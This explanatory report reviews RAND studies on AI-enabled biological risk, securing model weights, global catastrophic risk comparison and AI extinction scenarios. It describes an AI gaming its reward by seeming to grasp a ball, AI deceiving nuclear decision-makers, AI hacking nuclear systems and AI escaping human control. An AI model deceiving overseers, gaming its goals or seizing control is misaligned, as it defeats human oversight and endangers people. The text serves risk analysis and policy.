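The two papers also measured different things. Mouton and colleagues tested whether teams with a model wrote better plans than teams without one. Brent and McKelvey checked whether the models' laboratory guidance was correct, and had no comparison group. Both findings could be right, because a model can give accurate guidance and still add little to what a determined person could find in the literature. An author who knows the subject is also better placed to question a model than a novice, who may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong.

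Other RAND work supports part of Brent and McKelvey's case. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that a language model could write relevant step-by-step instructions for common laboratory procedures. They were testing software that grades such instructions automatically, and said they needed to study its accuracy more rigorously before drawing firm conclusions.

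Neither paper could settle the dispute about tacit knowledge, because nobody in either study did any laboratory work. The Norwegian case shows that one person managed difficult chemistry, but not how many others tried and failed, and keeping biological material alive and uncontaminated may require different skills. Resolving the dispute would require testing novices in a laboratory.

### Novices in a laboratory

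*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial with 153 people. It was not a RAND study. Most of the team worked at Active Site, an organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and one senior author was from METR, RAND's partner in the Canary project.

The participants were mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how. Everyone could search the web, and 77 of the 153 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each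 one.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference is far from statistically significant, and the confidence interval is wide, running from about a quarter of the success rate without models to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with models and 18.8 per cent without. At the much lower rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

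Some of the other results favour the models:

- **Growing cells:** 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger and was significant.
- **Partial progress:** the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
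- **All five tasks together:** an analysis that Hong and colleagues devised after the trial put the success rate on a typical task at about 1.4 times the rate without a model, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The pooled estimate is weaker evidence than a comparison planned in advance, but it uses much more of the data than the nine completions do. The results suggest that these models probably helped novices a little. A very large benefit on a typical task looks unlikely, at least given how these novices used the models.

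The results support both sides of the dispute about tacit knowledge to some extent. More than half of the people without a model learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult without a teacher. That supports Brent and McKelvey, since many people learned the skill from written and video material. On the other hand, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that novices benefit from watching someone do the work. The models also often gave wrong answers in a task that required analysing DNA sequences, which has little to do with tacit skill, and the novices were poorly placed to notice the errors.

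The trial doesn't show what a more capable attacker could do with a newer model. An actual attempt would be harder in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials. But they had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40 per cent of those given access to models never uploaded an image for help. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, and the models they tested are now more than a year old.

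### Specialised biological tools

Biologists also use specialised AI models, which are trained on biological data and can design proteins or predict how a virus might change. Experts in a discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) said these pose a different danger from general-purpose models such as chatbots. General-purpose models may give more people access to biological knowledge, while specialised models may let skilled people do things they could not otherwise do. The red-team study and the trial with novices both concern general-purpose models, so neither is evidence about specialised ones.

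In the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified more than 1,100 tools released since 2019. They assessed 57 of them in detail and rated 13 red, the level of greatest concern. The index evaluated advanced tools, according to RAND's follow-up project, the *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The share rated red, about a quarter, therefore can't be applied to all biological tools.

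A red rating is a judgement about a tool's potential for misuse and does not mean that anyone has misused it. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation by a RAND Europe researcher, lists faster discovery of drugs and vaccines among the benefits of the same abilities (Zakaria, 2026). The index is more useful for deciding which tools to examine first than for estimating the chance of an attack.

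Most of these tools are hard to use without training, which gives some protection against non-experts. That protection would weaken if a general-purpose model could operate the tools for them. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could do this, using seven language models set up as agents, meaning they could take actions such as browsing the web and running software.

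In one part of the study, the agents had to choose a suitable tool for a task. Many scored around 80 per cent when the question described a function, such as designing a protein, but all did worse when they had to work out which tool suited a realistic research scenario. In the other part, the agents tried to run two tools on simple tasks. They often succeeded, but most were inconsistent, and many failures came from ordinary mistakes in handling data or working without supervision. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help, so even a knowledgeable user might struggle to predict what information an agent needs.

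Companies' closed models often declined questions that seemed risky, so their scores partly measure their safeguards and may understate their ability. In *Five Things*, the newsletter writer mattsbiodefense (2026) pointed out that the most successful model was GLM-5.1, whose weights anyone can download. This is worrying for a policy that relies on refusals, because anyone who has a model's weights can try to train its safeguards away. The writer also thought the careful experimental design made the results harder to generalise. This seems right, because running two tools on simple tasks is a long way from designing a weapon, and further still from making one.

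### Canary and the move towards automated laboratories

Canary is meant to find such abilities before companies release a model. Its main funding comes from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme housed at TED. In RAND's *Canary*, Matheny describes it as RAND's first project to assess frontier systems during development. That page describes the project's aims and funding but gives no results. The study by Lee and colleagues, which RAND published on 25 June 2026, also credits the Audacious Project. It is probably part of Canary or closely related to it, although its funding statement does not mention Canary.

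Sella Nevo, who directs the center responsible for Canary, discussed the evaluations' findings in RAND's July 2026 interview *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*. He said that models "couldn't really do much" when the work began three years earlier, but could now work with cloud laboratories, which run experiments that customers order remotely, to design and make a variety of potentially concerning products with no human involved. He added that the models were getting closer to being able to synthesise pathogens on their own. He also said that the project had helped show industry and governments how to evaluate open-source models, and that testing models as agents had revealed abilities that earlier tests missed.

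If Nevo is right, the argument about tacit knowledge becomes less important, because a machine would do the handling that a novice might do badly. The trial by Hong and colleagues, in which people did everything themselves, would then be a poor guide to the danger. Success would still depend on whether the model's designs work, whether it can correct its own mistakes, and whether the laboratory checks what its customers order.

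The published evidence supports a weaker claim than Nevo's. RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested eight models on designing DNA segments, working with a machine that makes DNA, and writing laboratory protocols. Performance varied, but every model produced biologically coherent designs in at least some attempts. A design can be coherent without producing a working pathogen, and "some attempts" may mean frequent failure. Nevo named no models or products in his interview and gave no success rates. He is well placed to know what the evaluations found, and "getting closer" implies that the models had not got there yet, but outsiders can't check how close they are. When asked what concerned him most over the following year, he chose cyberattacks as the most imminent risk.

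## How can an advanced model be protected from theft?

A developer can block dangerous questions and suspend suspicious accounts only while people use the model through the developer's own service. Someone who steals the weights can run a copy elsewhere, without these safeguards or any monitoring. RAND therefore treats theft as a possible route to catastrophe. If a future model could help design a pathogen, a thief could use it to do so.

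In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues studied how to protect weights from attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states. They focused on weights partly because a thief who steals them avoids the cost of training. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. (The report's figure of $0.0065 per word should be per thousand words.) The developer also can't undo a theft. The researchers counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time.

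Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize a model's basic design, and much of the training data comes from public sources. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and most people who work with them never need to read the whole file. A company can therefore keep them in a few places and limit how fast data leaves. At one megabit per second, for example, copying two terabytes would take about six months.

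### Grading the attacks and the attackers

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, although they put the number at 31 in their conclusion. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and twelve were security specialists from government and industry. The others were independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats.

From these interviews and published sources, the researchers compiled 38 methods of attack in nine categories:

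- running unauthorised code
- stealing or misusing credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing that system
- attacks specific to AI, such as imitating a model by studying its answers
- eavesdropping and other unusual ways to reach data or networks
- physical entry
- compromising suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or threatening people

RAND's researchers included an attack method if they found it had worked in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to become practical, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. Readers can't check those cases, but a list without them would probably understate what states can do, since many of the national security experts said that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

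The experts then helped score how feasible each method was for five grades of attacker. The scores are a rough consensus, not an average, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for the three weaker grades but feasible for at least one of the stronger two, so a company that defends itself well against criminals may still lack whole kinds of protection.

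Each grade of attacker has a matching security level (SL). The table uses the original study's definitions, as reprinted in a RAND follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough upper limit of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
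| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with good access but far fewer resources |
| SL4 | Leading states' standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top priorities | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources |

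The claims are more tentative at higher security levels. A system at SL1 can "likely" stop amateurs, while SL5 means only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop most top-priority operations.

AI may also change which attackers belong in which grade. In his July 2026 interview with RAND, Nevo said that models able to carry out a whole cyberattack for a person with no skill might spread within a year. One amateur could then mount an operation that would have taken a professional team in 2024. The definitions would still work, because they compare an operation with the work of a given number of people, but SL2 would protect a company from fewer of its likely attackers.

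### What level 3 requires

SL3 is for a company that fears a criminal syndicate, a well-funded terrorist group, industrial spies or a disgruntled employee. The company must do everything in SL1 and SL2, such as encrypting the weights, guarding its data centers and logging every sensitive use. It also manages the weights centrally and lets staff work with them only through software that makes copying difficult. It strictly controls access to that software, for example by requiring more than one person's approval. People and automated systems look for unusual activity, and decoys help expose intruders. An elite outside team, given access to the company's designs and code, tests its defenses by attacking them, and also plays the part of a malicious insider.

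Many of these measures are meant to prevent theft by employees, who already have passwords and a reason to be in the building, so keeping strangers out doesn't stop them. Reducing the number of people who can reach the weights helps prevent such theft, as well as theft by an outsider who has taken over an employee's account.

SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, so that one still holds if the other fails. For example, an attacker with a one in five chance of beating each layer would have a one in 25 chance of beating both, if the layers really are independent. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 eight, because a state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found.

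At SL4, a company has to build protections for the most critical points into specialised hardware, because it can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware there. At SL5, it keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies that serve users. Nevo and colleagues wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. They thought some of the measures might take five years.

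These lists are expert judgements about what should work. The researchers did not test them by building a system to the SL3 list and measuring how often a syndicate broke in. They said the lists were not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and they expected to correct them. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed over details of SL3. Their views on the top levels ranged from the belief that SL3 would stop everyone to the belief that no system could seriously hinder a determined leading state. The lists are therefore a fairly reliable guide at the lower levels but closer to a first proposal at the upper ones.

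### What the companies have adopted

Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to its capability thresholds in February 2025. In 2026 it raised its standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+". According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, this adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. RAND's scale places those attackers at SL3, so the company has added its own step between SL2 and SL3.

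Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows the company to accept a model's risk without meeting the recommended security level if it judges the existing security adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. The company can also accept the risk if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

Anthropic once made firmer promises. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarises an earlier version of the company's policy, which required a security standard called ASL-3 for models that could help people with basic training to build weapons. The standard was aimed at theft by non-state attackers. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had also committed to pause if it could not implement the required measures before reaching the next capability level.

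Anthropic abandoned that approach in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. For the weapons risk, Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it promises only to look for ways to stop the best-resourced attackers, through "moonshot R&D".

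When Anthropic announced the change, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not currently possible. That is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a weaker reason not to promise SL4, because Nevo and colleagues expected SL4 to be costly but did not call it impossible. The case against promising SL4 has to rest mainly on Anthropic's other argument, that a company which pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals.

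RAND says many frontier laboratories now use its standard. The companies' documents use the standard's vocabulary but don't show how secure the companies are. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a specialist working on an SL5 standard noted the laboratories' actual security levels are not public. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described an outside assessment that neither the laboratories nor existing data centers could stop a state from stealing model weights.

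Some individual measures show signs of progress. RAND's urgent recommendations in 2024 included confidential computing, which protects data even while a processor is using it. Anthropic has published principles for running models with confidential computing, but this does not show that the company has protected all its weights this way.

### Data centers for the most capable attackers

RAND later worked on making SL5 achievable. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel, facilities and support across all four. It was meant to give the government and companies the option of SL5 protection in case it became strategically important.

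In a March 2026 talk, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Steve Comer of RAND and William Young said that designers should begin with the losses they cannot accept and choose a structure that prevents them. Designers more often start with a list of threats and check an existing design against it. The difference matters when the attacker is a state, which may use a method no one has listed.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Engineers would check the most important parts with formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs of how a component behaves. They would also leave out unnecessary features, since each one gives an attacker something else to exploit.

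RAND says that these facilities can be built today with proven technology. This is compatible with its pessimism in 2024, because the new design does a much narrower job. The facilities have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so they would suit national security work, emergency response and pilot projects better than a popular chatbot. They also run models that are already trained, so the weights would still need protection during training and research, when more people have reason to handle them. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the claim that such a facility would resist a leading state is still untested.

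The US government has begun related work. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from the federal standards agency NIST, examines threats and security gaps in AI data centers and makes basic recommendations. The draft responds to the Trump administration's call for new standards for high-security facilities, according to the legal briefing *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

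Even a perfectly secure data center would not protect what researchers know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques that improve models or make them cheaper to train. They consulted 20 experts and identified 44 methods of attack, six of them new to the framework. The experts worried most about people, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or a party. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one working model, a stolen technique could improve every later model the thief trains, if the thief has the computers and engineers to use it.

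### Cost, power and published weights

Security can slow research. At the top security levels, Nevo's experts disagreed most about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that a company could not protect its weights unless it cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave. Some thought such limits would barely affect legitimate use, while others thought they would do severe harm without stopping anyone. Protecting know-how would probably hinder research more, since the top levels could mean restricting researchers' travel and conversations.

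Nevo and colleagues replied that better software can reduce the conflict, because researchers can often do their work without being able to copy the weights. IAPS argues in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that building protections in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later. Outside RAND, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun a standard for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and they hold that such standards must take productivity into account. These answers are reasonable for SL3, but for SL4 and SL5 they are mostly plans, and nobody has shown that a leading company could work under such rules and keep its lead.

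Competition makes the cost of strong security harder to justify. A thief needs only one copy of a dangerous capability, so strong security at one company achieves little if a rival's equally capable model is easier to steal. Google DeepMind similarly warns that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them. But if one company's model is well ahead of the others, its security matters whatever its rivals do, because a thief can't get the same capabilities elsewhere.

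Another objection is that strict security could concentrate power. If only a few companies can afford SL5, and only with government help, very few organizations could end up controlling the most capable models. RAND's researchers don't take a side. They describe what each level of protection would require and leave others to decide which models and techniques should get it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the choice between spreading broadly useful techniques and controlling them "highly contested".

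That neutrality doesn't answer the objection, but two other replies are better. The first is that weak security would not spread power widely, because the attackers most able to steal from a frontier company are intelligence agencies, which would have little reason to share what they took. The second is that a company can restrict its own leaders. Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even a chief executive from bypassing the rules for using the most capable models. But this too is a recommendation for the industry, and it would work only if somebody could enforce the controls against the chief executive.

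RAND accepts that once a developer has published a model's weights, securing particular copies has no value. Nevo and colleagues thought the decision to publish should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access. Published models, such as the one that did best in RAND's tests with biological software, also reduce the value of protecting closed ones. Guarding a closed model keeps a dangerous ability from spreading only until someone publishes a model that can do the same. If that takes a few months, SL5 would be an expensive way to delay that spread, and whether it was worth it would depend on what governments and other defenders did with the time.

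## How did RAND assess AI beside other global catastrophic risks?

RAND's studies of biological weapons and stolen models each examine one route to catastrophe. In 2024 other RAND researchers compared AI with five other dangers that could set back civilisation: asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They concluded that AI would do harm mainly by making other dangers worse, and gave no probability for an AI catastrophe.

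### The law behind the study

The *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* began in the U.S. Senate that June as a bill to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk. In October its supporters offered it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and it became law as part of that bill on 23 December. Pielke (2024) notes in *Global Existential Risks* that both parties supported it.

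The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. They must then write a strategy for protecting civilians and test it in an exercise. The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It uses "existential risk" only for human extinction.

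The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA asked for help from the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, a federally funded center that RAND runs for the department. A government client therefore set the question, whereas RAND chose most of its AGI research itself. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) published the resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, that October. It came from RAND's homeland security division, not the division that houses the AGI work, although the researchers thanked Matheny, Alstott and Nevo for advice or introductions. Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop were responsible for the part on AI, and Edward Geist, who had co-written the 2018 study of AI and nuclear war, worked on the nuclear part.

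### What the researchers compared

Willis and colleagues reviewed published, unclassified research. They ran no experiments and did not poll experts. For each hazard they described how a disaster might unfold, and then considered the direct harm in four categories:

- **Mortality:** the rough number of deaths within a few years, in bands from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more".
- **Ecosystem instability:** damage to the natural systems that people depend on.
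- **Societal instability:** disruption of economies and governments.
- **Reduced human capability:** the loss of things such as health, ties to other people, or control over one's surroundings.

RAND considered severity, geographic extent and duration for the last three. The breadth matters for AI because leaving governments unable to function could count as a catastrophe even if few people died, and so could harm that built up slowly.

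The researchers estimated likelihood only where they thought the evidence allowed it. They described the quality of that evidence in words and used their judgement to place examples of each hazard on a chart running from low to high.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Few data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing, by an unknown amount |
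| Asteroids and comets | One about 3 km wide, enough for global devastation, every 10 million years or so | Geological record and astronomical observation | Constant or decreasing |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades and tipping points | Increasing |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Increasing |
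| Pandemics | No overall figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for accidents or engineered pathogens | Increasing |
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption every 15,000 years or so | Clear that they happen, limited on when, where and with what global effect | Constant |

The assessment is slightly inconsistent about whether the risk from AI is increasing. One table marks it as increasing, but the text beside it separates AI from the hazards that are getting worse, because the uncertainty is too large to judge the change confidently. The researchers most likely expected the risk to grow as people used AI more widely, but could not say by how much.

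### How AI could lead to catastrophe

Unlike an asteroid, AI has no physical effect of its own, so Willis and colleagues compared it to petrol poured on a fire that people had already lit. They described two ways AI could make a catastrophe more likely. Someone who wants to cause one could use AI to help, or AI could influence an important system in a way that conflicts with what people want.

The second can happen without malice, because developers usually train a system on a measurable goal that only approximates the real one. In a 2017 experiment, researchers rewarded a robot hand when a human observer thought it had grabbed a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to have grabbed the ball. Systems also fail when conditions differ from those in their training. One set of facial-analysis programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned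 women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, probably because their training images were mostly of lighter-skinned people. An attacker can also cause a failure on purpose, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car doesn't recognise it.

Such errors can be hard to find because even a model's developers may not know why it gave an answer, and retraining may hide a fault instead of removing it. None of these failures came close to a catastrophe, but they show that AI goes wrong in ways its makers did not intend. How much such failures matter depends on what people have put the AI in charge of.

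The researchers then considered what AI might do to the other hazards.

RAND's researchers thought it unlikely that a badly designed system would fire a nuclear weapon by itself. Like Geist and Lohn in 2018, they were more worried that leaders would trust AI too much, for example by gambling that it had found all of an enemy's missiles.

The evidence on pandemics is weaker. The main example is a 2022 experiment in which scientists changed a drug-discovery program to reward toxicity, and the program proposed new molecules for chemical weapons. But nerve agents don't spread from person to person, so the result has little bearing on pandemics. The same passage cites a chatbot's troubling suggestions from RAND's red-team research but doesn't mention that that research found no measurable help to attackers. The researchers did point out that someone who knows how to make a weapon still has to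 make it.

AI could damage the environment if, for instance, a farming system was designed to maximise crops with no value placed on forests. One estimate put the carbon dioxide from training a single model at about 600,000 pounds, as much as 55 average people emit in a year. AI might also help cut emissions. Willis and colleagues judged that AI was about as likely to cause an environmental catastrophe as people were without it, a likelihood that "seems high as it is".

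The last group of harms concerns economies, governments and infrastructure. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in a day. A similar failure across many banks could do great damage before anyone stopped it, and an attacker who corrupted the systems that manage a power grid could cut power to hospitals. Willis and colleagues thought that whether such a disruption became a global catastrophe would depend more on how fragile and interconnected these systems were than on any revolutionary AI ability.

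### AI takeover and the 30-year limit

Willis and colleagues were much more sceptical that AI might take control from humanity. They called its likelihood over a century unknowable, and found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen in the next 30 years. They wrote that even if people lost control of a very capable AI, it was unclear how it would cause a catastrophe, and they described the existing answers as thought exercises.

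It was fair to ask for concrete steps, and a separate RAND study in 2025 tried to work out steps that could lead to extinction. But the 30-year judgement is poorly supported. The sources cited for it are an article about AI consciousness and a paper on whether sudden leaps in language models' abilities are real, and neither could show what AI will be able to do by the 2050s. An AI doesn't have to be conscious to be dangerous, and abilities that improve gradually can still reach a dangerous level.

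The assessment also reflects the research available by early 2024, when most models were chatbots that answered questions. Willis and colleagues had no results comparable to those from RAND's later tests with biological software, which used agents that act on their own.

### Why there is no probability for AI

Willis and colleagues declined to rely on multiplying the probability of an event by the harm it would do, as risk analysts often do, partly because evidence was so sparse for several of the hazards. They also thought that one number per hazard would hide important differences between them. Unlike an asteroid's orbit, which follows known laws, a nuclear war depends on what particular leaders decide.

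RAND called the risk from AI "deeply uncertain", a technical term for cases in which analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how the main forces interact, what the probabilities are, or how to value the outcomes. It gave two reasons. First, nobody has a credible probability for the underlying dangers, such as nuclear war, and AI adds new ways for things to go wrong. Second, the outcome depends on rules that governments have not yet made.

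Willis and colleagues reported other people's estimates, but treated them as a record of opinion. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be "extremely bad", with extinction as an example. A 2016 survey had found the same figure, and a similar one in 2019 had found 2 per cent. None of these questions was limited to 30 years, the period in the Act. A smaller study covered a period closer to that, and its 80 participants put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5 per cent. But many of them studied existential risk, and people who choose that field probably worry about it more than most.

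Without a probability, nobody can make the kind of calculation Matheny made for asteroids in 2007. The assessment cites his argument as one of several views, along with the objection that following it could sacrifice people alive today for people who may never exist. The researchers said they wanted a method that both sides could accept. That is sensible for a government document, but it gives officials no way to tell how much money AI deserves compared with, say, vaccines.

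### Five researchers, three answers

While the assessment was under way, RAND's researchers disagreed about whether AI was an existential risk. In a discussion RAND published in March 2024, two of five researchers said it was, two said it wasn't and one was unsure, according to The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity’s Greatest Challenge Yet*.

Jeff Alstott, who then directed RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, was one of those who said yes. He worried that AI could give attackers the knowledge to build weapons, and RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) quotes him as losing sleep over "the resurrection of smallpox". Benjamin Boudreaux, who works on ethics and technology, also said yes, but he feared a slow catastrophe that wore away institutions and people's control over their lives. He thought humanity could lose what matters most even if everyone survived, for example if people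 no longer did anything meaningful or felt connected to one another.

Nidhi Kalra and Jonathan Welburn said no. Kalra was more concerned about dangers such as climate change and nuclear war than about AI making them worse, and pointed out that humans had proved very resilient. In Welburn's worst case, the owners of capital held all the technology, wealth and power, but he expected humanity to survive.

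Edward Geist was unsure. He called AI a potential "amplifier for human stupidity" and compared it with nuclear weapons. He said today's arsenals probably could not kill everyone, but a country could build one that might.

Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Boudreaux's loss of meaning would not count as an existential risk under the Act, because it need not kill anyone. Alstott and Kalra's disagreement was more substantial. Both thought AI would cause harm through existing dangers, but Alstott expected it to remove the main obstacle to a devastating attack, while Kalra trusted people to withstand what followed.

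Kalra, Boudreaux and Geist all worked on the assessment. Kalra's image of petrol on a fire became the central idea of its AI chapter, and the category of reduced human capability can include Boudreaux's concern. Alstott, who was not on the team, would probably have given more weight to weapons, so it would be a mistake to read the chapter as RAND's official view.

### What the comparison can support

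Some risks are straightforward to compare because they have a long record. At the rates in the assessment, the chance over the next 30 years is about one in 500 for a supereruption and about three in a million for a 3-kilometre asteroid or comet hitting the Earth. A new theory is unlikely to reverse their order.

The assessment does not let a planner rank AI above or below the other catastrophic risks. Willis and colleagues warned that low confidence in an estimate is not the same as a low probability. A lack of evidence is reassuring only if people have looked in a way that would have found the danger. Astronomers track large asteroids, so it is good news that they know of none on course to hit the Earth soon. There was no comparable way to search for a future AI that might escape control.

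Even a long historical record can also leave a risk uncertain. People have lived with nuclear weapons for about 80 years, yet estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century still cover almost the whole range of possibilities. The dangers from AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics all depend on human choices, and past frequency is a poor guide to them. These risks also overlap. An attack with a pathogen that AI helped to design would count as both an AI catastrophe and a pandemic, so adding up the six risks as if they were independent would be a mistake.

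The researchers may have gone too far in avoiding numbers, because a rough range is sometimes enough to make a decision. Someone who put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 30 years anywhere between 1 and 20 per cent would rank it above a supereruption. Willis and colleagues could reply that nothing supports the 1 per cent either. But governments still have to divide their budgets, and officials who do so without stating a probability are implicitly assuming one.

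The comparison is more useful for choosing precautions. Willis and colleagues recommended research to reduce the uncertainty, and strategies that would work tolerably well in many futures. For AI, they listed safer design, human oversight of high-risk decisions and a pause in development, but marked response and recovery as "not applicable" because they could not tell what form the disaster would take. This fits badly with their account of AI. If AI does most of its harm through pandemics, wars and infrastructure failures, then the vaccines, food stocks and emergency plans they recommended for other hazards would also help after an AI catastrophe.

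## Could AI cause human extinction?

RAND's 2024 comparison of hazards described the existing accounts of an AI takeover as thought exercises. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), another RAND team, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, tried to be more concrete by examining three ways an AI might kill every human being. They found no plausible way to do so with nuclear weapons, but could not rule out extinction from engineered pathogens. They concluded that very potent greenhouse gases could cause extinction, although it was unclear what AI would contribute.

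Vermeer, a physical scientist, proposed the project and began it as a sceptic. In his Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he says that pandemics and nuclear war are more real to him than "AI doom". He mentions the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a one-sentence declaration that hundreds of AI researchers signed, which calls for the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He dates the statement to 2024, but it came out in May 2023, and a critical response, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, appeared on the 31st of that month.

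### The hypothesis and the test

Vermeer and colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively" an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for an AI to kill them all with any tool it might have. They then tried to disprove this by working out in detail how an AI might do it. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a news article that quotes their report at length, calls these scenarios wargames, although nobody played them as games.

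The researchers defined extinction as the death of every human, so a disaster that ended civilisation but left survivors would not refute the hypothesis. They also asked only whether an AI that set out to cause extinction could succeed, not whether one would ever try.

RAND's study covers only part of the case for worrying about AI. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, the philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors analyse that case as an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. RAND's study examines how much power it would take to destroy humanity. It has little bearing on whether AI will become that powerful, or on what goals a powerful AI would have.

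The study therefore can't produce a probability of extinction, and Vermeer doubted that such probabilities help policymakers. He reports that forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10 per cent. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster can defend such a figure to a sceptic with past cases, a deduction from theory or personal judgement, but that each method works only if the two already share assumptions that neither can prove. The figures may also measure different things. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who estimate the chance of "doom" mean extinction, while others include lesser disasters.

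Because RAND's hypothesis included the word "conclusively", a scenario did not refute it if the researchers could not decide whether the scenario would work. That is a legitimate way to set up a test, but an undecided case adds little support for the hypothesis. A government would usually want assurance that no scenario is a serious possibility, and the study doesn't provide it.

### Nuclear weapons

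Vermeer and colleagues considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could deliberately give AI models a role in its decisions about nuclear weapons. An AI could deceive leaders, either with messages that made an enemy seem more threatening or with false technical data. Or an AI could take control of nuclear systems without permission, most likely by hacking them. In its critique of the study, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) notes that the researchers took deception and unauthorised control seriously.

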